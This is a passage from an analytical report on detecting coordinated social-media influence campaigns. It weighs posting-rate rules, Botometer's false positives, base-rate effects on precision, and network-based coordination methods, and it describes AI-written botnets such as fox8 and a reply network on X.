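A score of ten per cent may not mean the accounts did badly, because the best positions usually include the original author's, and an account that joins later can't match the number of people who repost directly from the author. The UK analysis doesn't include a score for a random set of ordinary users, so it is hard to know whether the coordinated accounts did worse than others. The accounts also may not have belonged to a campaign, since the researchers identified them only by how similarly they behaved.

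Di Marco and colleagues also studied state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified. For these, they built networks from the reposts and simulated an idea spreading from the campaign's accounts, with a 30% chance of passing along each link. They compared this with starting from the same number of well-connected accounts or random ones. The campaign accounts did better than the well-connected ones in most of the Iranian campaigns and in Ecuador's, but generally did worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns.

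These results suggest that some operators place their accounts where messages could spread, which is a reason not to dismiss all campaign accounts as irrelevant. The results don't show that messages did spread, because the simulation measures position in a network of past reposts and gives every link the same chance of passing on a message, however often an account posts. The researchers also kept only the statistically significant links and the largest connected part of each network, so many accounts that nobody responded to may have been excluded before the comparison.

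### Whether campaigns need busy amplifiers

The first premise is that a campaign needs accounts to pass its messages on. In the broadest sense this is nearly always true, since a message has to reach people somehow, but it doesn't have to reach them through amplifiers. In Turkey the slogan spread through the trending list, and in Romania paid influencers did some of the spreading. A reply under a journalist's post relies on the journalist's followers for its audience.

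Campaign accounts also write many posts of their own. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, examined tweets that 43 state-backed campaigns sent through 496 outside apps, which let a program control many accounts at once. Only 22% of the 21 million tweets were reposts. One group of 48 apps appeared in 12 campaigns, probably because someone rented it out as a service, and just 0.4% of its output was reposts. Other groups of apps were used to boost content, with the same pool of accounts posting through several of them. The study left out Twitter's own apps and other widely used ones, so reposts that people made by hand are mostly missing. Still, a detector that looked only for reposting would have missed most of this automated activity. The tweets date from 2021 or earlier, before AI made original text easy to produce.

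The third premise fails in its simplest form, because showing the same post to the same few followers again does little, as far as anyone has measured. Frequent posting has a better chance of making up for a small audience when each post appears somewhere new, such as in replies to hundreds of different people. To get onto trending lists or make a view look common, operators gain more from adding accounts than from posting more on each one. An operator with 300 posts to make in a day would probably do better to spread them over 300 accounts or 300 conversations than to send them all to the same 40 followers.

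## Flagging single accounts, and the genuine users who get flagged

Even if busy amplifiers do little for a campaign, their posting rate could still reveal them. The simplest way to use it is to judge each account separately, with a fixed rule or a score. Researchers and journalists did this on Twitter for over a decade and often flagged ordinary people.

### Cut-offs for posts per day

Early rules set very different posting thresholds. A review by the Social Science Research Council mentions a 2016 study that searched for bots among accounts with at least 15 tweets a month. The Oxford Internet Institute's benchmark from the same year was 50 a day, a hundred times as high.

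DFRLab based its 2017 cut-offs of 72 and 144 posts a day on how long a person could plausibly keep posting. Over twelve hours, 72 posts is one every ten minutes, and 144 is one every five. In its guide, DFRLab gave no error rate for either cut-off and warned against relying on any single sign.

DFRLab calculated the rate by dividing an account's total posts by its age in days, which can hide a burst of activity. An account that posted 300 times a day for one month and then stopped for eleven months would average 25 posts a day and stay below all three daily cut-offs. Counting only the past week's posts would catch such a burst, but it would also flag football fans who post heavily during a World Cup.

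A posting rate measures only activity, however an analyst calculates it. First Draft's *How Twitonomy can be used to identify suspicious online behaviour*, a guide for journalists, describes an account that averaged 177 posts a day over a week, all but one of them reposts. First Draft called this abnormal but not a sure sign of automation. BuzzFeed News compared suspected bots with one of its own news editors and found that the editor's activity was close to theirs.

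### Ratios and bot scores

A rule that also uses follower counts is closer to the detection proposal. One option is the ratio of daily posts to followers. The invented account from the first section, with 40 followers and 300 reposts a day, has a ratio of 7.5, the same as someone with two followers who posts 15 times a day. Having few followers inflates the ratio, so new users look suspicious. Separate cut-offs for posts and followers avoid this problem.

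Another ratio compares how many accounts someone follows with how many followers they have. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Bots* that it is especially useful for finding fake followers, the accounts that people buy to look popular. Such accounts follow many others and attract few followers, but they don't need to post at all.

Bot scores combine many such measures. The best known comes from Botometer, which launched in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, language, timing and connections to judge how closely the account resembles known bots. The developers trained the program on accounts already labelled as bots or humans. It builds many decision trees, each of which classifies an account through a series of yes-or-no questions. The original score was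 the share of trees that classified the account as a bot.

A score of 0.7 therefore didn't mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot, although many users read it that way. The developers later adjusted the scores and added a separate estimate of that chance, using Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score).

Here P(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, which they set at 15%.

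On labelled accounts, the early versions had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen bot would score higher than a randomly chosen human at least 90% of the time. That is good performance, but it doesn't show what share of flagged accounts would be bots on a platform where bots are rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to a campaign. A rule catches 60% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It produces 6,000 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones, so its precision is below 6%. The general formula is

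precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the share of genuine accounts that the rule wrongly flags. The table keeps the same rule and changes only the number of campaign accounts.

| Campaign accounts | Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 600 | 99,990 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 | 99,900 | 5.7% |
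| 100,000 | 1% | 60,000 | 99,000 | 37.7% |
| 1,500,000 | 15% | 900,000 | 85,000 | 91.4% |
| 5,000,000 | 50% | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 98.4% |

The same rule can therefore perform very well in tests and fail on a platform. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 benchmark datasets, and in ten of them more than a quarter of the accounts are bots.

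An analyst can raise the base rate by searching only where a campaign is likely to be active. Suppose 50,000 accounts use a political hashtag and 2,000 of them belong to a campaign. The same rule would have a precision of 71%. But people who join political arguments probably post more than average, so the rule may wrongly flag more of them. If it flagged 5% of the genuine users instead of 1%, precision would fall to 33%.

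A second test also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the original example, adding a second rule with the same error rates would leave 3,600 campaign accounts and 999 genuine ones flagged, if the two rules made their errors independently. Rules based on posting rate and on the share of reposts would not make independent errors, because both could flag a fan who reposts all evening.

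### Bot scores on real accounts

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify. They included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots that mostly described themselves as bots. The sample was weighted so that 15% were bots, and the cut-off of 0.76 came from an earlier study of German party followers. Precision (the share of flagged accounts that were bots) was 59%, and recall (the share of bots that were flagged) was about 20%. With only the German politicians as the human accounts, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%.

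Over three months in 2019, 27% of the main group of self-described bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who had scored above the cut-off and found only one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. This answers the objection for these politicians, but the test used Botometer's third version, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that the fourth performed better overall.

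*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) repeated the method of the earlier study, which had estimated that 9.9% of German party followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In the 2019 repeat, Botometer put 51.8% above the same cut-off. Gallwitz and Kreil examined 109 of these accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

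Gallwitz and Kreil then checked 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. They found no sign of automation in 116, and the other five were harmless. They concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed".

They also point out that choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, since a lower cut-off makes sense only if bots are common. Researchers therefore can't measure that base rate just by counting the accounts above the cut-off, because the reasoning would be circular. Even Botometer's 15% figure came from an earlier version of Botometer.

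Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include some of Botometer's developers, objected in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) that Gallwitz and Kreil had used a different definition of a bot. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for malicious accounts that pretended to be human. The paper also objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had labelled as human some accounts that posted news headlines automatically, and that testing one tool could not justify a verdict on an entire field.

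The last point is fair, and the first explains some of the disagreement about news feeds, but not why Botometer flagged the woman who wrote to Microsoft. A broad definition of a bot is also less useful for finding influence campaigns, because many harmless accounts are partly automated.

A well-run fake persona might have fooled Gallwitz and Kreil when they checked accounts by hand. But they matched many of the vaccine accounts to named people with jobs, so those accounts are unlikely to be fake.

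Hays and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in the training data. On one popular dataset, they could separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy by checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's genuine users came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the check worked because of how researchers had collected the accounts, not because of how bots behave.

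One of their experiments is especially relevant to small accounts that post often, because its classifiers were trained on little more than the numbers of followers, accounts followed and tweets. A classifier trained on one dataset usually did little better than guessing on another. The busy accounts may be bots in some datasets and humans in others.

They also trained classifiers on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. In six of ten cases, balanced accuracy was between 52% and 57%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of bots and humans that a classifier labels correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

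Cresci and colleagues called it unfair to compare general detectors with simple rules trained on the same dataset used for the test. They also argued that any dataset of bots will have quirks, because one operator's accounts naturally resemble each other. This is a good defence of the people who collected the data, but if each operator's accounts have their own quirks, a detector trained on the last campaign may miss the next one. Cresci and colleagues say that bot detection is "nowhere near" solved, and suggest putting more effort into finding coordinated groups.

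The two sides also disagree about how to use the scores. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of scores in two groups of accounts instead of choosing a cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this too, because groups with the same share of bots can have different spreads of scores. A platform couldn't use either approach to decide what to do about a particular account.

### Genuine users who post constantly

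A rule based on posting rate would have avoided most of Botometer's mistakes about German party followers, because it ignores people who hardly post. The detection proposal is more at risk of flagging genuine users who post often to a small audience, and its fourth premise is that there are few such users.

The best-studied heavy posters are the 2,107 registered US voters who shared most of the fake news in the panel assembled by Baribi-Bartov and colleagues. In the first of three checks for automation, the team sampled accounts with Botometer scores of at least 0.7 and read their tweets without knowing which group each account came from. Even in this high-scoring sample, only 7.1% of the heavy sharers looked automated, and the upper limit given in the first section comes from this figure. Part of the reason may be that the panel had few bots to begin with, because it contained only accounts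 matched to voter records.

Second, the team found nothing unusual in the group's posting times. Third, about 3.5% of the group used apps that could post automatically, compared with 8.7% of the people who shared the most genuine political news. These checks could have missed sophisticated automation, and they can't show whether anybody was directing the group's members.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues report, however, that the heavy sharers had a median of 1,148 followers, seven times the panel's median of 163. A rule that flagged only accounts with fewer than 100 followers would spare most of them. This difference is the strongest evidence here for the fourth premise, and it fits Pew's finding that active users tend to have more followers.

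But some genuine users have good reasons to post often to few followers. Companies run giveaways that people enter by reposting an advertisement, and someone who enters dozens a day doesn't need followers. A fan may open a second account to promote a band without annoying friends. Six of the 109 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil checked had posted through game apps, which often reward players for advertising the game.

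Automatic feeds can fit the pattern too. The vaccine sample included an account with six followers that automatically shared articles about airlines and travel. It also included a hospital doctor who had used a service to tweet about hospital topics for a year and gained 11 followers. Gallwitz and Kreil don't give posting rates for these accounts, so they may not have posted often enough for a rule to flag them. First Draft's *How to spot a bot (or not)* points out that news organisations also post often. However, a well-known one usually has too many followers to be flagged.

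Activists are harder to classify. Some join "follow trains", in which people follow one another to gain followers quickly. An activist who succeeds at this would soon have too many followers to fit the pattern, but Botometer's training data included accounts labelled as bots because they seemed to have taken part in a follow train. An activist who doesn't join one, such as a party member who keeps reposting an appeal to vote, could look exactly like an amplifier.

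None of these studies counted the genuine users who combine a high posting rate with a small audience. For half of the flags to be correct in the worked example, the rule could wrongly flag only about one genuine account in 1,665, or 6,000 in total. A few popular bands could have that many devoted fans between them. The fourth premise may well be true if "few" means less than 1%, but the detection method requires less than 0.1%.

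### The Yandex claim

In October 2026, many people accused whole political communities of being full of Russian bots, without examining individual accounts. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts together received 6.3 million views.

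Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the chart most often cited as evidence to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. According to the chart, automated traffic from Yandex's network on 11 October was only 0.4% of its most recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. The chart didn't measure social media accounts, although one popular version had Reform UK's logo beside it.

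Graphika, which analyses online networks, then checked the communities. On 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than on the previous Sunday. In the preceding 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

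By then the claim had spread beyond X. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had posted a chart showing AfD activity falling by 30% and then 56%, with the caveat "if confirmed". The chart had no source and didn't identify the platform. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim the next day, with the headline claim that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

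Graphika's figures show that the supposed evidence of Russian control didn't exist. They don't prove that all the accounts were genuine, since an operator could run accounts from somewhere other than a Yandex data centre. They also show how much a political community can post. The AfD-related accounts averaged about 39 posts each that Sunday, not far below the Oxford benchmark, so an observer who already suspected bots could easily have found accounts that seemed to confirm the suspicion.

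### The cost to people who are wrongly flagged

If the platform in the worked example suspended every flagged account, it would remove almost 17 genuine accounts for each campaign account. The operator could easily replace a lost account, but a genuine user might lose contacts built up over years and the ability to post during an election. If the platform instead showed genuine users' posts to fewer people without telling them, they might never learn there was a decision to appeal.

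Being called a bot harms genuine users even if they aren't suspended, because it gives others a reason to ignore what they say. The accounts that the vaccine study labelled as bots included a paediatrician, a paediatric nurse and a former World Health Organization director. The study counted their tweets as bot content when it examined how much of the vaccine material people were exposed to came from bots. Many researchers remove suspected bots before analysing a debate, so a poor detector can lead them to remove real participants.

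These mistakes probably affect some groups more than others. Detectors learn from labels that people assign, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are quicker to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer worked worse on German accounts than on American ones. The heavy sharers of fake news were disproportionately older people, women and registered Republicans, so a rule against frequent reposting could affect them more.

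A platform that still wants to limit someone who shares hundreds of false stories can do so without claiming that the person is fake. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest limiting reposts to help reduce exposure to fake news. A daily limit for everybody would accuse no one, though it would restrict some harmless enthusiasts. The retired nurse in the earlier example, who reposts medical news 300 times a day to 40 followers, would have to choose which stories to share. If the platform instead suspended small accounts that post often, her neighbours would lose the person they ask about medical news.

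## Flagging coordinated groups of accounts

A platform can avoid many of these mistakes by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike instead of individual accounts that behave oddly. Someone who reposts all evening may just be enthusiastic, but if fifty accounts all repost the same forty obscure posts, something probably connects them.

An operator can tune each bot's activity so that it doesn't stand out, as Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. But the accounts still have to push the same material to have a joint effect, so a method that looks for shared material can find them even if each posts only five times a day.

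### Building the network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the method that much later work builds on. With the comparison step that researchers have since added, it goes like this:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a recorded action that two accounts can have in common, such as sharing a link or reposting a post.
2. Record which accounts left which traces.
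3. Give rare traces more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Compare that similarity with what independent users would produce.
6. Keep only the strong ties.
7. Extract clusters of accounts that have strong ties to one another.

Suppose 1,000 accounts post about a local election. Two viral posts each get reposts from 500 of them, and three obscure posts each get reposts from ten. Four of the accounts reposted the following:

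| Account | Viral 1 | Viral 2 | Obscure 1 | Obscure 2 | Obscure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| B | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| C | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| D | yes | yes | – | – | – |

A common weight for a trace is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that left the trace. A viral post gets ln(3) = 1.10 and an obscure one ln(101) = 4.62. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. For each post that both accounts reposted, multiply their two weights, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two accounts' lengths, where an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For A and B this gives

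(2 × 4.62²) / (1.10² + 2 × 4.62²) = 0.97.

| Pair | Posts in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Two obscure | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| C and D | Two viral | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| A and D, B and D | One viral | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| A and C, B and C | One viral | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Weights make A and B the most similar pair instead of C and D, but they don't solve the whole problem. If C had not reposted the third obscure post, C and D would have identical records and a similarity of 1 even with weights, although they would have reposted only two posts that half the accounts reposted.

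The comparison with independent users keeps the tie between A and B but removes the one between C and D. If each post's reposters were a random selection of the 1,000 accounts, the chance that B would repost both of A's obscure posts would be (9/999)², or one in 12,321. The chance that C would repost both of D's viral posts would be about one in four.

A single surviving tie is still weak evidence. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 40 pairs of independent users could pass a test with a threshold of one in 12,321 by chance. But if the same ten accounts reposted both obscure posts, all 45 pairs among them would have strong ties, and chance would be a very poor explanation for the cluster.

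### What independent users would produce

In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of ties between accounts and left a formal comparison with independent users to future research. A percentage cut-off always keeps some ties, even if nobody is coordinating. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) note in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that standard clustering methods have a similar weakness, finding groups even in random networks. In data on 26 exposed campaigns, they could nearly always extract a set of accounts with significantly dense ties, whether or not it matched the campaign.

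A null model describes what the data would look like if accounts acted independently. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) shuffles which accounts shared which items, while approximately preserving how much each account shared and how popular each item was. It draws 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. A pair's p-value is, in effect, the share of these random similarities that are at least as high as the pair's real similarity.

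Their results complicate the search for busy accounts, because independent accounts tend to look more alike the more often they use hashtags. In hashtag data from a Cuban campaign, two independent accounts would typically have a similarity of about 0.2 if each had used hashtags ten times, and above 0.9 if each had used them 500 times. Silva and colleagues compare two real pairs that both had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because its accounts were less alike than equally active independent accounts usually are.

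An account that makes 300 reposts a day tends to resemble other busy accounts in the same debate, whether or not anyone coordinates them. An analyst who flags it for high similarity and then cites its posting rate as further evidence counts the same fact twice.

### Fewer wrong flags

In the previous section's example, with 10,000 campaign accounts among 10 million, the single-account rule had a precision below 6%. Suppose a group method catches 40% of the campaign accounts instead of 60%, but wrongly flags 0.01% of the others instead of 1%. It would make 4,000 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, for a precision of 80%. It would miss 2,000 more campaign accounts than the single-account rule, but wrongly flag almost 99,000 fewer genuine users.

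If the platform had only 1,000 campaign accounts, precision would fall to 29%. The 0.01% false positive rate is also an assumption, and existing tests are too small to check it. Silva and colleagues scored 5,035 genuine accounts across nine campaigns, so a 0.01% rate would produce an average of only 0.5 false positives.

With group methods, a single mistake also produces many wrong flags. If the platform in the example mistook one fan club of 1,000 people for a campaign, the number of wrong flags would double.

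### Combining several traces

Accounts that have links, hashtags and reposts in common with the same partners are more suspicious than accounts that have only one of these in common. Large groups are easier to detect because they contain many pairs of accounts. A group of 100 accounts has 4,950 pairs, so it can be detected even if the evidence from each pair is weak.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* works out how weak. For independent pairs, −ln p averages 1. For coordinated pairs it averages 1 + μ, where μ is the strength of the signal. To find a fairly small group of k accounts among n, μ must be at least about

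√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

When the signal is below the detection limit, any test's rates of false alarms and missed groups add up to at least 34%. Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is about 0.3 for a group of 100 and 1.2 for a group of ten. Practical methods may need a stronger signal. Combining M independent, equally informative traces divides the limit by √M, so four traces would halve it. But real traces are seldom independent, since people who share the same links often use the same hashtags.

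Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues combine four traces: hashtags, links, mentions and reposts. Each time two accounts use the same item, their score for that trace rises by

e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1),

where Δt is the time between their actions, n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how quickly the evidence fades. A hashtag that only the two of them used counts ten times as much as one that 11 accounts used. The method then looks for clusters across all four traces.

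They tested it on the same 26 campaigns against 19 other methods and variants. It had the best average rank (3.12) on a measure that rewards large clusters made up mostly of campaign accounts. Its best cluster often contained only campaign accounts but missed many of them. In a Spanish campaign and one run from Ghana and Nigeria, every account in that cluster belonged to the campaign, but the cluster contained only 43% and 45% of the campaign's accounts, respectively. In a campaign from the United Arab Emirates, it contained 3%. The researchers suggest that adding traces can break a group into fragments. The other fragments may appear as separate clusters, but an analyst would have to recognise that they belong together.

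Pote and colleagues tested another trace, the app that sent each tweet. For each account, they counted how many kinds of trace significantly linked it to any one other account. Including apps raised the median AUC across the 26 campaigns from 0.56 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score improved in every campaign except Cuba's, but 0.64 is still poor. X has since removed the app data, so outsiders can no longer use this trace.

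Shared software can also link accounts that have little to do with each other. A Russian and a Venezuelan campaign ended up in one cluster because both used Twibble.io, a commercial service that posts articles automatically.

### Why ALETHEIA scores so highly

*ALETHEIA* reports much better results, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96% on Reddit and an average of 98% on X. It uses a graph neural network, which describes each account by its place in a network of replies, reposts and similar interactions, and combines that description with those of the account's neighbours. The model learns from labelled examples which combinations belong to troll accounts.

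The test conditions were much easier than a real search. The researchers trained the system on 80% of the accounts and tested it on the other 20% from the same campaign. They built the Reddit network by starting with known Russian trolls and adding users who had replied to them or reused their post titles, but a platform looking for a new campaign has no list of trolls to start from.

A more serious problem with the X test is that its data included the campaign accounts' tweets but not those of ordinary users. Every reply, repost and mention in the network therefore came from a campaign account, and ordinary users appeared only as recipients. A system could score almost perfectly by checking whether an account had ever replied to, reposted or mentioned anyone, which would be useless on a platform where everyone's posts are visible.

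The Reddit test included ordinary users' posts, so its results are more informative. A version that used only the text of posts did about as well as guessing (AUC 0.51), while one that used only network position reached 0.92. This supports looking at groups of accounts instead of reading posts one at a time. The system's reported recall of 94% seems to be the average of its recall for trolls and for ordinary users, because it matches the system's AUC exactly. If so, the system found about 87% of the trolls.

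The creators of *ALETHEIA* recommend that people review its flags and that flagged users be able to appeal.

### Testing on campaigns that platforms have already caught

All these results come from exposed campaigns. All the studies except *ALETHEIA* used the same archive of campaigns that Twitter removed several years ago. If Twitter found some of them because their accounts shared the same links or software, a method that looks for shared links and software will do well on them. Campaigns that avoided such traces may never have entered the archive. Recall is therefore probably higher on the archive than it would be on all campaigns, though nobody knows by how much.

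The archive's comparison accounts are a strength because they are harder to tell apart from campaign accounts than random users are. Di Marco and colleagues explain that the archive's compilers chose users who had posted with the same hashtags at around the same time as each campaign.

But the mix of accounts in this test is nothing like a real platform's. Silva and colleagues scored only accounts that had shared at least ten different items also used by enough other accounts. This requirement excluded about half of the campaign accounts and over 96% of the genuine ones, so about half of the scored accounts belonged to a campaign. As with the bot benchmarks, good precision in such a test is weak evidence of good precision on a real platform.

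The results also varied widely between campaigns. The best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75, but this ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rank genuine accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's. That range is a better guide than the average to how the method might perform on a new campaign. Pote and colleagues avoided training on labelled campaigns because tactics vary so much between them.

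*TeleTwin* (2026) adds channels with AI-written posts to data from up to 195 genuine Telegram channels, then measures how well detectors find the added channels. In a simulated version, the fake channels either have no followers or each have five simulated channels that can forward their posts. The researchers know which channels are fake without waiting for a platform to identify them. But the fake channels behave as the researchers expect a campaign to behave, so a detector could pass this test and still miss a real campaign that behaves differently.

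### Acting together and acting at the same time

Accounts can coordinate by repeatedly taking part in the same things or by acting within moments of each other. Silva and colleagues test only for repeated participation in the same things, by shuffling who shared what and ignoring when they shared it. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* tests for close timing, by keeping what each account shared and shuffling the times.

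A campaign can show one pattern without the other. An operator's staff may work different shifts, so their accounts promote the same links hours apart. Pote and colleagues therefore treat close timing as possible evidence of coordination but not a requirement. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues simulated six fake accounts that took turns being active. Their method split the accounts into two groups when it used one trace, but placed them all in one group when a second trace was added.

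Close timing is also easy to misread. The simplest null model in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* spreads actions evenly over the period, so two people who both post after work can look coordinated. Another keeps each account's usual hours, but people who react to the same breaking news can still look coordinated. A third draws from the times at which everyone shared the item, which allows for a sudden rush. For most traces, the choice of null model changed the conclusion about whether the campaign was detectable.

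Very short time limits for reposts did poorly in the comparison of 20 methods. Looking for reposts within ten seconds of the original had an average rank of 13.65, and allowing 60 seconds improved this only to 11.08. Counting how many reposts two accounts had in common over a week, ignoring any closer timing, came last at 15.35. The new method's score for reposts, which uses both repetition and timing, ranked 5.85 on its own. The methods differ in other ways too, so timing may not explain the whole gap. A fixed limit can also work well, since linking accounts that mentioned the same user within five minutes of each other had the second-best average rank, 3.38.

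### Fans, protesters and spammers

A null model can show that accounts did not act independently, but this is also true of fans and protesters, so better statistics may only make an analyst more confident about flagging them. Members of a fan club repost everything a band posts, and many do it the minute a new single comes out. Protest organisers may tell supporters what to post and when. Even strangers can look coordinated if they use the same share button on a news site, because the button writes identical posts.

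Spam is probably a bigger source of irrelevant clusters. Toya and colleagues found that most organised repeated reposting in their data from X was commercial.

Some account owners don't know that they are taking part in a coordinated group. Pote and colleagues connected a test account to a web game from the RoundYearFun family. Without notice, the app used the account to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts. Many players' accounts could form a tight cluster this way, even though each belongs to a real person.

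To conclude that a cluster is an influence campaign, an analyst needs evidence that someone is hiding who runs the accounts or that the accounts act together. In the study of posting software, one cluster of twelve accounts shared a set of five apps, and activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts only reposted, drawing on both real newspapers and fake local news accounts for American cities. Twitter had already linked them to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation. The timing suggested shared control, but the fake news accounts make deception the obvious explanation.

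Software can't yet reliably distinguish malicious coordination from grassroots activity. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues say their method needs a human analyst to do this.

### Where posting rate and audience help

Once an analyst has a list of clusters, posting rate and audience size can help them decide which to review first. Suppose one cluster has 500 accounts with 40 followers each, and another has 12 accounts with 5,000 each. The first reaches at most 20,000 followers and the second at most 60,000, so the smaller cluster may be more urgent. But if the 500 accounts mostly reply to journalists, their follower counts understate their audience, and the larger cluster might need review first. Posting rate shows roughly how much more a cluster will post while it waits for review.

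Neither a high posting rate nor a low follower count establishes coordination. Five hundred accounts that each have 40 followers and make 300 reposts a day could be unconnected fans of 500 different bands. A high posting rate makes accounts easier to test for coordination because there is more activity to compare, but this is as true of genuine users as of campaign accounts.

The invented account and the retired nurse from the earlier sections have identical numbers. Group evidence could tell them apart if the invented account keeps reposting the same obscure posts as dozens of others, while the nurse chooses her own medical stories. If the invented account works alone, there is no group to compare it with, so it will look no more suspicious than the nurse.

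## Whether AI-run campaigns fit the pattern

The best-measured AI-run networks used accounts with few followers, as the detection proposal predicts, but those accounts posted only once or twice a day. Several of the campaigns reported in 2026 are hard to place in the first section's table of audiences and posting rates because the published reports lack those figures.

| Campaign | Accounts | Followers per account | Posts per account | Cell |
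|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 botnet (2023) | 1,140 | 74 | 150 in total | Small audience, low rate |
| US election reply network (2024) | At least 686 | 24, mostly fake | About 190 in eight months | Small audience, low rate |
| Data-centre posts reported by X (2026) | About 200, from a farm of 200,000 | Not given | 2 or 3 | Probably small audience, low rate |
| Iranian AI agents (2026) | Not given | Nearly 80,000 in total | Not given | Unclear |
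| Chinese AI agents (2026) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Unclear |
| IntelEye's AI agents, Israel (2026) | About 1,000 working | Not given | Not given | Unclear |
| Iranian fake journalists (2026) | 7 personas | Readers of about a dozen outlets | About 14 articles | Borrowed audience, low rate |

Most of these figures are averages, so a few very busy accounts could be hidden among many quiet ones.

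### Two networks that posted about once a day

ChatGPT used to begin many refusals with the phrase "as an AI language model", and careless operators sometimes posted the refusals. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer extracted all 1,140 accounts that did so and named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

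On average, the accounts had 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 accounts, and had tweeted about 150 times. Even if the average account posted all its tweets after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it tweeted only about once a day until the search ended in April 2023. Reposts and quotes made up 38% of the tweets and replies another 36%, so the accounts were partly amplifying other posts. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency, which makes fox8 closer to commercial spam than to an influence campaign.

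*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented a political network on X. Its accounts supported Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic senators and backed a losing candidate in each of two Republican primaries. They made about 130,000 posts between late January and mid-September 2024. New accounts joined steadily over that period, so a typical account was active for perhaps four months and posted less than twice a day.

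Every post was a reply to a genuine user, and a language model wrote each reply to suit that user's post. Many of the replies were about sports such as ice hockey and baseball, probably as camouflage. The accounts did not respond when someone replied to them.

The earlier studies of replies lacked a figure for how many views a small account's reply gets. For this network, Linvill and Warren put it at several dozen for a typical post. At 40 views each, 130,000 replies would get 5.2 million views, although the accounts had almost no genuine followers. The invented account from the first section, which has 40 followers and reposts 300 times a day, could get 12,000 views a day at that rate by writing replies instead. Its reposts would get as many views if all 40 followers saw every one, but the replies would reach many more people.

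Views are a weak measure of influence, though. The whole network received 2,453 reposts, or one for every 53 replies, and nobody measured whether the replies changed opinions.

The average account in each network posted far less than the Oxford benchmark of 50 posts a day, so that cut-off would miss it. It would have met the minimum of 15 tweets a month used in the 2016 bot-detection study. But Pew found that the most active quarter of American users had a median of 65 tweets a month, so the lower cut-off would also cover at least one in eight genuine users before any check on followers.

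### The bot farm that X reported

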